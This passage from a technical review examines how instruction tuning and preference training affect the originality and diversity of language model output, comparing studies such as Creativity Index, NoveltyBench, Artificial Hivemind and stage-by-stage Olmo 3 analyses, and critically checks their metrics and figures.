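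Suppose that the first six words of the ten-word sentence "At the end of the day the lighthouse ate itself" occur together in the collection, and that no other run of five or more words does. At L = 5 and L = 6, only the last four words are unique, so the L-uniqueness is 0.4. At L = 7 nothing matches, so it is 1. The sum over these three lengths is 1.8, out of a possible 3.

Checking every run of words in a long text would be slow, so Lu and colleagues wrote a search program that finds the longest match from each starting point and reuses it for the next. The program can also count close paraphrases as matches by comparing the embeddings of individual words. Their reference collection was RedPajama, which has about 900 million web documents.

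Lu and colleagues had GPT-3, Llama 2 and OLMo models write several paragraphs of a novel from a human author's opening sentence, and compared each base model with its tuned counterpart. The Creativity Index was on average 30.1 per cent lower after tuning when they counted only exact matches, and 8.9 per cent lower when they also counted paraphrases. They suggest that tuned models have learned a style of writing that people prefer, which would affect wording more than content.

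The gap between human authors and tuned models instead grew from 52.2 to 102.5 per cent when paraphrases counted. The contrast suggests that much of the base models' advantage lay in unusual wording for content already on the web. Lu and colleagues attribute the effect to RLHF, but their comparison has the same limits as Mohammadi's. The tuned OLMo model, for example, was trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

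Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, argue that a measure of novelty should also take quality into account, because nonsense is original too. They calculate it in three steps:

1. Split the text into all its overlapping n-grams, and find the share that never occurs in the model's own training data. This share, O, is the text's originality.
2. Have GPT-4o rate the quality of the text from 1 to 5, and rescale the rating to a number Q between 0 and 1.
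3. Take the harmonic mean, 2OQ / (O + Q), which is low if either number is low.

The lighthouse sentence has six five-word runs, two of them within the familiar opening. Its originality for n = 5 is therefore 4/6, or 0.67, while its L-uniqueness at the same length is 0.4. If its quality were 0.5, its novelty would be 0.57.

Padmakumar and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo base model and its tuned version on 250 prompts for each of three tasks. The models completed children's stories, wrote single lines of poetry, and solved practical problems with unlikely household objects. The base model saw five worked examples before each prompt. Both quality and originality were higher after tuning:

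| | Quality, base | Quality, tuned | Unseen 5-grams, base | Unseen 5-grams, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.766 | 0.852 | 0.374 | 0.422 |
| Lines of poetry | 0.394 | 0.617 | 0.413 | 0.705 |
| Problems | 0.458 | 0.620 | 0.520 | 0.559 |

The gain in originality was large only for poetry, the task most similar to the tuning examples. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.53 to 0.62, so they are a usable but imprecise guide to quality. Each model wrote only one answer per prompt, so the results don't measure how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary.

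### Why the two measures can disagree

Padmakumar and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the reference collections. They searched the models' own training data, while Lu and colleagues searched RedPajama, a general sample of the web. This could explain why base models look more original in Lu and colleagues' results. If a base model copies a passage from a training document that RedPajama lacks, the passage counts as new in the Creativity Index but not in the share of unseen n-grams. Neither paper scores the same texts against both collections, so the size of this effect is unknown.

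The two measures also treat long matches differently. Suppose two 100-word texts borrow from the same collection. Text A contains ten separate five-word matches, and text B contains a single match of eleven words. Text A has ten familiar 5-grams and text B has seven, so B scores as more original on Padmakumar and colleagues' measure. B scores as less original on the Creativity Index, which adds up L-uniqueness for each L from 5 to 11. The matches in A lower L-uniqueness only at L = 5, by 0.50, while the match in B lowers it by 0.11 at each of the seven lengths, or 0.77 in total. A model that borrows rarely but at length can therefore score well on Padmakumar and colleagues' measure and badly on the Creativity Index.

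The writing tasks were also quite different. A model has more chances to use its habitual phrases in several paragraphs of a novel than in a single line of verse, and the five worked examples may have influenced the base model's wording.

Finally, only one of the measures, novelty, includes quality. If a model's originality stays at 0.5 while its quality rises from 0.4 to 0.6, its novelty rises from 0.44 to 0.55 even though the share of new text is unchanged. The later version of Padmakumar and colleagues' paper, *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, adds the OLMo-2 family. Its abstract still reports that post-training reliably improves novelty, but now attributes the gain to better quality. The first version's finding that originality itself rises rests on a single pair of models, as Padmakumar and colleagues noted. Shypula and colleagues also include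 quality, but in a measure of diversity, not novelty.

Both measures of novelty depend largely on wording, and the expert writers in Saakyan and colleagues' study rarely found new wording creative in itself. In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) measure novelty of meaning instead. They search all of a model's pretraining data for the 100 passages whose embeddings are closest to the generated text. A second model compares these passages with the text piece by piece, and the researchers keep the highest similarity score for each piece. They divide the scores by the typical score for human writing on a similar task, so a result below 1 means the model's text is less similar to its training data than the human text is.

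Davydov and colleagues applied this to the base and tuned versions of SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training data. They found that tuning substantially increased novelty, even after they allowed for changes in style. To avoid rewarding mistakes, they counted only correct answers to mathematics and factual questions, and only rewritten passages that stayed close enough to a reference version. The result supports Padmakumar and colleagues' first version over Lu and colleagues, but the models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the tasks allowed far less freedom than writing a story or a poem.

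## Repeated answers to open questions by base and tuned models

Many requests that aren't for creative writing still have more than one acceptable answer. For example, someone may ask a model which car to buy, how to learn to code or which colour goes with the word "obligation". Studies of such questions differ in how much they show about tuning. One compares base models with tuned ones, another mostly compares models with and without preference tuning, and two large benchmarks mainly measure how often tuned models repeat themselves.

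### Ten answers from Qwen3-14B

A common way to check whether a model is unsure is to ask it the same question several times and see whether the answers disagree. The check fails if the model gives the same answer every time, whether right or wrong. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured how often this happens using TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as "What happens if you eat watermelon seeds?"

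The main comparison used 200 of these questions and the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters. Each version answered every question ten times at a temperature of 1.0, with a limit of 40 tokens per answer. Liu then grouped similar answers into clusters.

| | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Average clusters per question, out of 10 | 9.26 | 3.58 |
| Questions with all ten answers in one cluster | 1.0% | 28.5% |

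The tuned model's ten answers all fell into one cluster on 57 questions, compared with 2 questions for the base model. Both versions ran with the same 4-bit compression, so compression does not explain the gap. Liu concludes that alignment (instruction tuning together with RLHF) causes the loss of diversity.

This is a large effect of post-training as a whole, but the share due to preference tuning is unknown because Qwen3's developers have not released a version with SFT alone. The conclusions we can draw about meaning depend on how the clusters were made.

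### Same wording or same answer

Liu splits each answer into pairs of adjacent characters and puts two answers in the same cluster if the Jaccard overlap between their sets of pairs is at least 0.4. If A matches B and B matches C, all three belong to the same cluster, even if A and C have little in common.

Overlap of character pairs, like overlap of words, is a poor guide to meaning. "It is safe" and "It is not safe" share 9 of their 12 distinct character pairs, counting spaces and ignoring capitals. This overlap of 0.75 is high enough for them to count as the same answer.

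Some of the published figures are also hard to reconcile with this definition. In a check on 30 questions, which used character pairs and a threshold of 0.6, all ten answers from the tuned model Mistral-7B-Instruct formed one cluster for 63.3 per cent of the questions. In the 200-question comparison, which used a looser threshold of 0.4, this happened for only 1.0 per cent. The rate should have gone up, because loosening the threshold can only merge more answers. Possibly the larger comparison used pairs of words, which would be a much stricter test. In either case the clusters depend on wording, so one answer phrased in ten ways can be counted as ten clusters.

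Unusable answers would also raise the base model's count. Liu inspected the answers and reports that they were meaningful, not random text, but doesn't say how many were usable.

For the tuned model, there are also results from methods that try to compare meaning. They disagree widely:

| How the tuned model's answers were grouped | Questions with all ten in one cluster |
|---|---|
| Overlap in wording of at least 0.4 | 28.5% |
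| Each answer entails the other (three classifiers) | 6.0% to 9.0% |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.85 | 71.5% |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.95 | 18.0% |

The entailment test separates two answers whenever one contains a detail the other lacks, so it probably finds too many clusters. A loose embedding threshold probably finds too few. Liu argues that the high rates from embeddings show that the wording measure understates the problem. These rates suggest that the tuned model often rephrases one answer, but they don't show that tuning caused this, because Liu did not group any base model's answers by meaning. Two short answers to the same question tend to have similar embeddings whatever their source, so the base model's rate would probably also rise if measured with embeddings.

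The abstract of *The Alignment Tax* obscures this gap. It compares a rate of 33.5 per cent for answers of up to 200 tokens with 0 per cent for the base model. The first figure comes from embeddings of Mistral-7B-Instruct's answers, and the second from overlap in wording.

The limit of 40 tokens also makes a large difference. Liu repeated the test on 50 questions with longer limits:

| Limit on answer length | Average clusters, tuned model | All ten in one cluster |
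|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens | 3.02 | 32% |
| 100 tokens | 7.46 | 10% |
| 200 tokens | 8.30 | 8% |

The base model's rate stayed near zero at every length, so the models still differ. But at 200 tokens the tuned model's average is not far below the 9.26 clusters the base model produced in the main comparison. The tuned model may start its answers similarly and vary them later. It may also make the same point each time but elaborate on it differently, and a measure of wording cannot detect that repetition.

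TruthfulQA is also an imperfect test of open questions because many of its questions have a correct answer. When asked what Paul Revere said on his midnight ride, a tuned model gave both the popular misquotation "The British are coming!" and the more accurate "The Regulars are coming out". Some of the variety Qwen3 loses in tuning may be misconceptions, and Liu does not compare how often the base and tuned versions were right.

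### Smaller effects in other model families

Qwen3-14B is the most extreme case in *The Alignment Tax*. On the same 200 questions, the tuned version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters averaged 7.27 clusters and Mistral-7B-Instruct averaged 7.87. Liu also tested two families with an SFT-only version:

| Average clusters (all ten in one cluster) | Base | SFT | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B to Zephyr | 9.28 (0%) | 8.63 (1.5%) | 8.01 (4.0%) |
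| Llama 3.1 8B to Tülu 3 | 9.46 (0%) | 9.02 (0%) | 9.31 (0.5%) |

Zephyr's last stage is DPO, while Tülu 3 goes through DPO and then RLVR. Liu concludes that DPO, not SFT, is the main cause of the collapse. Liu bases this on the percentages in brackets, which for Zephyr represent 0, 3 and 8 questions out of 200. When measured by the average number of clusters, SFT and DPO contribute almost equally to Zephyr's loss, at 0.65 and 0.62. In the Tülu 3 family, SFT lowers the average by 0.44 and the later stages restore 0.29 of that. These results support Liu's other conclusion, that the effect depends on the training recipe, more than they support the claim that DPO is generally to blame.

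### Simulated people and human disagreement

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, asked whether a language model could replace a group of people in a psychology experiment. To do so, it would have to reproduce the differences between people. Varied answers alone do not show this, because people who share a view but are unsure of it can also give varied answers. Murthy and colleagues therefore compared the variation in answers within an individual with the variation across the population.

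In their colour task, earlier human participants had chosen the colour they most associated with a word from a set of 88, and then chose again in a second round. Models gave a six-digit colour code instead. For each of 199 words, Murthy and colleagues collected two codes from each of 150 simulated participants. They measured the distance between colours in CIELAB, a system in which distance approximates how different two colours look. The score for a word is

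d = average over participants of |internal distance − population distance| / √2

The internal distance is the distance between one participant's two choices, and the population distance is the average distance between choices by different participants. If the two are equal, d is zero. People scored 15.82 on average, and one person's two choices were usually closer together than choices by different people.

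A simplified example shows how the score works and where it can fail. Suppose half of a large group always picks blue and the other half always picks grey, and these colours are 40 units apart. Everyone's internal distance is 0 and the population distance is about 20, so d is 20/√2, or 14.1. If everyone instead chooses between the two colours by tossing a coin, half the participants have an internal distance of 0 and half have 40. Both values differ from the population distance by about 20, so d is again 14.1. As printed, the formula therefore gives the same score to people with firm, different associations as to people who are all guessing. Averaging the internal distances before subtracting would avoid the problem, because the guessers would then score 0.

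When every simulated participant receives the same prompt, their answers all come from a single distribution, as if one participant had answered 300 times. Any score d above zero then comes from chance variation. Participants can differ systematically only if their prompts differ, so Murthy and colleagues also gave each one either a persona with a race, gender, home town, age and occupation, or some unrelated text. With those prompts, the score also includes differences between prompts. It is therefore safer to treat d as a rough index of spread than as a measure of distinct points of view.

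In their other task, participants answered questions such as "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" The questions compared each of ten animals with every pair of the others, and did the same for ten American politicians. A statistical model grouped participants with similar patterns of choices, without fixing the number of groups in advance, and estimated the probability that the population held more than one concept of a word. In the human data, that probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians.

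### Results for simulated populations

Murthy and colleagues tested five pairs of models with 7 billion parameters. Each pair contained one model they classed as not aligned and one tuned on preferences, which in most cases came from AI systems instead of people.

- **Base model:** The only one was Llama 2. It gave too many invalid answers in both tasks, so the study has no usable base result.
- **Models with and without preference tuning:** The preference-tuned models were less diverse on average. Regressions across the model families estimated a difference of −0.495 on the colour score and −0.079 on the probability of multiple concepts.
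- **Human comparison:** No model reached 15.82 on colours. A few models without preference tuning reached the human level on concepts.
- **Exceptions:** The Gemma pair did not follow the pattern in the colour task when temperature was varied, or in the concept task. Some high-temperature settings in the concept task were exceptions too.

Both differences were statistically significant. The drop for concepts is nearly a fifth of the human value for animals, while the colour difference is only about 3 per cent of the human score, if the colour coefficient is in the score's own units. The models also did not reproduce the greater human disagreement about politicians. Murthy and colleagues speculate that developers may target political topics more heavily in alignment.

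Not all of the pairs isolate preference tuning. Starling was trained from Openchat, which had already gone through a form of reinforcement learning. Zephyr was paired with Mistral-Instruct, but Liu traces Zephyr to a different SFT model, so the pair also differs in supervised training. Tulu 2 and its DPO version are a cleaner comparison, but Tulu 2 was excluded from the colour task because it gave too many invalid colour codes. The colour result is consistent with a loss of diversity from preference tuning, though differences in earlier training could account for part of it.

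### How often tuned models repeat themselves

The two benchmarks are larger and closer to ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues built NoveltyBench from 1,100 prompts. They wrote 100 themselves that call for random choices, facts with many valid answers, creative writing or opinions. The other 1,000 came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They sampled ten answers to each prompt from each of 20 tuned models at a temperature of 1.0, and included no base models.

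Their count of distinct answers depends on a classifier trained on 1,000 of the team's annotated pairs. The classifier compares each new answer with one randomly chosen member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does. On 100 pairs held back for testing, the classifier agreed with human labels 79 per cent of the time according to the main text, but 71 per cent according to the appendix. Individual counts are therefore noisy, although the differences between some models are large.

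Zhang and colleagues also calculate a utility score that accounts for quality. A reward model rates each answer from 1 to 10, repeated answers count as zero, and each position in the sequence has 80 per cent of the weight of the one before.

| Tuned model | Distinct answers, out of 10 | Utility, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 5.24 | 3.76 |
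| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Larger models in a family often gave fewer distinct answers, although the 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave fewer than the 405-billion one. The smallest Llama model gave the most distinct answers of all but had a low utility score, which suggests that many of its answers were poor. Because size affects the number of distinct answers this much, comparing a small base model with a large tuned one would be weak evidence about the effect of tuning. It is also uncertain whether much larger models would show the same differences that Murthy and colleagues found at 7 billion parameters.

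For a human comparison, eight members of the research team answered the 100 prompts they had written. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars. GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five sample answers. Its five rolls of an imaginary 20-sided die were all between 13 and 17. GPT-4o clearly failed to simulate the die, but repeating the same car may be acceptable. Zhang and colleagues note that any one person would probably keep recommending the same car, and that some users may want a model to be equally consistent.

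In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected a larger set of prompts, also from WildChat. They used GPT-4o to identify 26,070 questions with many acceptable answers, and these questions became the Infinity-Chat dataset. Over half ask for creative content and more than a fifth ask for an explanation of a concept, though a question can belong to more than one category.

For their main test, Jiang and colleagues chose 100 of the questions, had people confirm that they were open-ended, and drew 50 answers to each question from each of more than 70 models. The main results cover 25 of these models. When answers were sampled at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9, the average cosine similarity between a model's answers to the same question exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers to different questions had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2.

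Jiang and colleagues do not compare any base model with its tuned version in their main results, and they leave open whether the repetition comes from pretraining data, alignment or something else. Other researchers have tested the effect of training more directly by running Infinity-Chat prompts on successive checkpoints. Karouzos and colleagues report losses of diversity in Olmo 3's answers to questions about contested values.

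### What a similarity of 0.8 means

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the reference range of 0.1 to 0.2 is too easy to exceed. The range makes a similarity of 0.8 sound even closer to repetition, but any two relevant answers to the same question share a topic, much of their vocabulary and often a format, even if they express different ideas. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the range as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

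Schaeffer and colleagues looked for a better baseline using answers that Jiang's team had shared from 43 of the original models. They selected pairs of answers that gave different ideas for the same prompt, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. When they used a language model to label the ideas, the median similarity of these pairs was 0.703, and 20 per cent scored above 0.8. When they separated the ideas by clustering embeddings, the median was 0.723, and 32 per cent scored above 0.8. The clustering result is less independent because it uses embeddings both to choose the pairs and to score them.

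With a baseline this high, an average of 0.8 still allows a fair amount of variety. Suppose pairs with different ideas score 0.71 and pairs with the same idea score 0.90 (an invented figure). The average is then 0.805 when half the pairs share an idea. This would happen if the answers were split evenly between two metaphors, or if about 70 per cent used one metaphor and the rest all differed from each other.

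Some repetition of ideas remains after this correction. Jiang and colleagues report that 61.2 per cent of pairs exceeded a similarity of 0.8 even with a sampling method intended to increase diversity, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. But the corrected baseline pools answers from many models. Answers from a single model share its style, which could raise their similarity even when the ideas differ.

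Schaeffer and colleagues also collected new answers from 15 commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote 50 metaphors on each of twelve topics. The average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805, close to the original result, so the problem appears to persist in newer models. Answers from the same model were most similar on the topic of time, which is also the topic of the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*. Generalizing from that example alone would therefore exaggerate how much these models usually repeat themselves.

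Human answers to the same prompts would show how much variety to expect from people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource answers to three of them. They did not use these answers as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

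## Diversity at each stage of training in openly released models

Some developers publish a base model, its final tuned version and the checkpoints in between. The Allen Institute for AI does this for its Olmo models and also publishes the training data. Researchers can therefore give the same task to the base model, the SFT checkpoint, the DPO checkpoint and the final model, and see how much diversity each stage removes when the architecture and pretraining are the same.

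This is a cleaner comparison, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a training method. Each stage uses its own data, so a drop in diversity after DPO reflects training with DPO on one particular set of preference pairs. Each stage also starts from the previous checkpoint, which may already have lost most of its diversity. Three studies have measured diversity stage by stage in Olmo models, and they disagree about which stage matters most.

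### Thirteen versions of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. One is the base model. Three are from the Think line, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and three are from the Instruct line, which answers directly. Both lines go through SFT, DPO and RLVR. The other six, called RL-Zero, were trained from the base model directly with reinforcement learning, using rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following or general tasks.

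The 15 tasks include summarising news, writing code, writing stories and discussing contested topics. Most have 500 prompts, and each model answered each prompt 16 times. The researchers deleted the Think models' reasoning before measuring diversity, so the scores cover only the final answers. The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's score.

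| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think and Instruct lines both end with just over a third of the base model's diversity, and SFT causes the largest average drop in each. In the Instruct line, however, DPO reduces diversity by about the same proportion as SFT. SFT leaves 62 per cent of the original diversity, and DPO then removes 23 percentage points, or 37 per cent of what was left. In the Think line, DPO removes only about a tenth of what SFT leaves.

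Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the lines to the SFT data, which came from two models for Think and from a wider set of sources for Instruct. They advise developers who want varied output to avoid imitating only one or two models. Their explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the Instruct model's SFT began from the Think SFT checkpoint. Its loss of 38 points therefore combines the Think model's loss of 62 with a later recovery of 24. The more varied data may have caused that recovery, but further training of any kind might have done the same. Training the same base model separately on each dataset would be a better test.

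Karouzos and colleagues state that Think lost more diversity than Instruct at SFT on all 15 tasks, but in their results Instruct lost more on two of them. These are IFEval, which tests whether answers obey instructions about format, and WildBench, a set of requests from real users.

The paper suggests that DPO has a small effect in the Think line because a model with little variety assigns similar probability to the better and worse answers, which leaves DPO little to correct. This remains a hypothesis, though, and DPO learns from pairs of answers that the developers prepared in advance, so those answers don't become more alike when the model's own outputs become less varied.

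The RL-Zero results show that reinforcement learning need not reduce diversity much, although some losses were large despite the average of 93 per cent. On Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, three of the six versions lost about half of the base model's embedding distance. The RL-Zero models were also much less capable. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they got between 50 and 61 per cent right on the first try, compared with 93 per cent for Think. On tasks like this, the other lines lose diversity partly because they give fewer wrong answers.

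### Stories by Olmo 3

For creative writing, Karouzos and colleagues used WritingPrompts, a collection of story premises from Reddit. They had GPT-4.1 mini compare each tuned model's stories with the base model's.

| | Embedding distance | Vendi Score, out of 16 | EAD | Comparisons won against base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.540 | 6.9 | 0.23 | |
| Think, SFT | 0.240 | 2.9 | 0.73 | 96.8% |
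| Think, DPO | 0.205 | 2.6 | 0.83 | 98.0% |
| Think, final | 0.199 | 2.6 | 0.80 | 97.3% |
| Instruct, SFT | 0.276 | 3.2 | 0.72 | 93.1% |
| Instruct, DPO | 0.225 | 2.8 | 0.80 | 96.9% |
| Instruct, final | 0.202 | 2.6 | 0.79 | 97.3% |

On stories, SFT caused the largest loss of diversity in both lines. It removed 56 per cent of the base model's embedding distance in the Think line and 49 per cent in the Instruct line, while DPO removed a further 6 and 9 points. Nearly all the improvement in quality also came at SFT. The six RL-Zero models, whose rewards did not concern creative writing, kept almost all of the base model's diversity. Their stories were no better than the base model's, winning between 49 and 55 per cent of comparisons.

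The high win rates mean that GPT-4.1 mini usually rated the tuned models' stories above the base model's. Every model in the study whose stories improved also lost variety, so the results don't show whether that loss was necessary for the improvement.

EAD, which measures variety in wording, rose while embedding distance fell. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the tuned models use varied vocabulary to say much the same thing. But part of the rise in EAD may come from repetition in the base model's answers. The researchers allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens, and a base model that often failed to stop and began repeating itself would get a low EAD score.

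### Contested questions

Some of the Think line's largest losses of diversity were on two sets of questions that Karouzos and colleagues associate with differences in values. Embedding distance fell by 78 per cent on PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with language models about values and controversial subjects, and by 79 per cent on TruthfulQA. The researchers suggest that two source models cannot provide the range of views that such questions require.

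Other results from the same study weaken that explanation. The Instruct model, with its wider range of sources, lost just as much diversity on PRISM. The Think model also lost 80 per cent of its diversity on XSum, where the task is to summarise news articles and opinions hardly matter. Many TruthfulQA questions are also about facts rather than opinions.

The Instruct line also lost its diversity at different stages on the two sets:

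| Change in the Instruct line, as % of base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | −65 | −11 | −1 |
| TruthfulQA | −7 | −48 | −12 |

Both rows show the same model with the same training, so which stage reduces diversity most depends on the task. In the Instruct line, DPO reduced diversity more than SFT did on six of the 15 tasks, including TruthfulQA and two of the three summarisation tasks.

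Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller embedding distance cannot show which opinions have disappeared. A model could drop a minority view and still phrase its answers in many ways, or keep every view while writing each answer to the same template. The NLI scores give a little more information. On PRISM, the base model scored 1.09 and the Instruct model scored 0.95, so the Instruct model's answers no longer contradicted one another on balance. The Think model's score remained slightly above 1.

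### Answers without written reasoning

The Think models reason before they answer, which could itself make the answers more alike, for instance if every run produced the same plan. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning section, so that the model began its answer immediately. They report that diversity did not recover, and conclude that the loss is in the trained model rather than the format of its answers.

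The results support this for contested questions, where the distance on PRISM rose only from 0.091 to 0.102. On stories it rose from 0.199 to 0.245, an increase equal to about 13 per cent of the gap between the Think model and the base model. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that written reasoning may impose a template on the plot.

Summarisation is harder to reconcile with their conclusion. Without the reasoning, the distance on a Reddit summarisation task doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got much worse, with the share that GPT-4.1 mini preferred to a reference summary falling from 38 to 12.5 per cent. Much of the added variety may therefore come from bad summaries, but the measured diversity did recover.

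### Measuring flatness in fiction

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, studied four larger models from the same family, each with 32 billion parameters: the base model and the SFT, DPO and RLVR versions from the Instruct line. They took human stories from three sources and cut each one at 40, 60, 80 and 90 per cent of its length. Each model completed each story five times from each cut, at a temperature of 1.2 and a top-p of 0.95. The researchers compared these continuations with the author's own ending on three properties.

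**Thematic motion** is how a story moves from one subject to another. The researchers convert each sentence into an embedding and measure the distance from each sentence to the next. They then divide the standard deviation of these distances by their mean, which gives the *coefficient of variation*. For example, steps of 0.8, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.2 have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so their coefficient is 0.2, while four equal steps have a coefficient of 0. A story that dwells on one subject and then changes abruptly has a higher coefficient than one that advances in even steps.

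**Affective prevalence** is the share of sentences that express particular emotions. A classifier gives each sentence one of 28 labels, which the researchers group into surprise and curiosity, conflict (such as anger or disgust), neutral, and everything else. On 1,000 test sentences, the classifier agreed with GPT-5.5 on the group 66 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues argue that the classifier's errors would make human and machine writing look more alike, because the same classifier labels both.

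The **linguistic diversity** scores use embeddings designed to represent style and ignore subject matter. One score is the variance in average style across continuations, divided by the same variance for the human endings. Another, the squared *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD²), measures how far the model's style is from human style. It adds the average similarity between two human sentences to the average similarity between two model sentences, then subtracts twice the average similarity between a human sentence and a model sentence. It is close to 0 when the two collections have the same mix of styles.

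Thematic motion and affective prevalence measure variation within a story, not per-prompt diversity. A model could write ten flat stories with ten different plots for the same prompt. Style variance compares continuations of many different stories, so it mostly measures across-prompt diversity.

### What each stage did to the stories

The largest source was 3,023 stories that *The New Yorker* published between 1945 and 2019. The results for these were:

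| | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation of thematic steps | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Surprise and curiosity, % of sentences | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Conflict, % of sentences | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Neutral, % of sentences | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |
| Style variance (human = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
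| MMD² from human style | | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The lengths of the thematic steps become more even at SFT and again at DPO, and RLVR changes little. The final model's average step is slightly longer than the human writers', but its step lengths vary less. When Li and colleagues shuffled the sentences within each continuation, the coefficient fell by 0.023 for human endings but only 0.005 for the final model's. This suggests that much more of the variation in the human endings depended on sentence order.

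The emotional changes are larger. About 79 per cent of the base model's sentences expressed surprise, curiosity or conflict, compared with 41 per cent of human sentences. SFT reduced the model's share to 37 per cent, and DPO reduced it to 22 per cent. By Li and colleagues' figures, the final model is further from human writing than the base model only in its share of neutral sentences, and by less than one percentage point, although they write that it is further on each of these emotional markers. On conflict, for example, the base model was 27 points above the human share and the final model is 12 points below it.

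This affects how Li and colleagues answer the objection that tuning might remove the base model's excesses, as a good editor would. They reject it partly because the tuned model overshoots the human level, but the base model was further from that level. The figures suggest that SFT corrected most of the excess and DPO then went too far.

Some of the base model's variety may be disordered text. Its continuations of *New Yorker* stories averaged about 41 words per sentence, compared with 16 in the human endings, which suggests that many were not ordinary prose. Sampling at a temperature of 1.2 makes such output more likely. The number of sentences also affects the style score. When the researchers scored eight sentences from each continuation, the base model's style variance fell from 6.03 to 2.50 times the human value, but the tuned models remained well below the human level.

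Li and colleagues also measured per-prompt diversity directly, though only in style, by comparing the five continuations that each model wrote from the same opening. The variance among the five was 0.83 times the base model's after SFT, 0.37 times after DPO and 0.43 times after RLVR. The average distance between two continuations rose to 1.14 times the base model's after SFT, then fell to 0.73 times after DPO. DPO had a much larger effect than SFT on this test, and the finding doesn't depend on comparing one model with many human authors.

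### Separating the model from its prompt

The step from the base model to SFT changes the prompt as well as the model. The base model received only the beginning of the story, while the tuned models received a chat message telling them to continue it in the same style and voice. To estimate how much the prompt mattered, Li and colleagues gave the base model a similar instruction in plain text. They recalculated all the scores on matched stories, so the values differ slightly from those above. "Workshop" refers to 230 stories that 28 recruited writers wrote from prompts, and "self-published" to 100 stories from StoryStar, a free website.

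| | Base | Base with instruction | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Thematic steps** | | | | | |
| *New Yorker* | 0.093 | 0.100 | 0.086 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Workshop | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.078 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Self-published | 0.109 | 0.110 | 0.093 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| **Surprise, curiosity or conflict, %** | | | | | |
| *New Yorker* | 79.0 | 68.9 | 36.5 | 22.0 | 20.7 |
| Workshop | 44.6 | 46.2 | 23.3 | 19.6 | 18.7 |
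| Self-published | 37.1 | 37.0 | 31.3 | 18.0 | 16.9 |
| **Style variance (human = 1)** | | | | | |
| *New Yorker* | 3.02 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Workshop | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Self-published | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.45 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The instruction makes little difference in most rows. The main exception is style in the *New Yorker* continuations, where the instruction, rather than SFT, accounts for 2.32 points of the 2.50-point difference between the base model and the SFT model.

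With the instruction in place, SFT causes a larger drop than DPO in six of the nine rows, including all three for thematic steps. For self-published stories, DPO causes the larger drop in emotion and style, and SFT increases the variety of styles. The two are about equal for *New Yorker* style. The base model received the instruction without a chat template, so the remaining difference at SFT could include an effect of the template.

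### Professional, workshop and self-published stories

In the human-written endings, surprise, curiosity or conflict appeared in 41 per cent of sentences for *The New Yorker*, 27 per cent for the workshop stories and 23 per cent for the self-published ones. The final model was 20 percentage points below the human level for *The New Yorker*, 7 points below for the workshop stories and 6 points below for the self-published ones. Li and colleagues conclude that tuning compresses professional fiction most. This holds for emotion but not for thematic steps, where the gap was slightly larger for self-published stories (0.025) than for *The New Yorker* (0.023).

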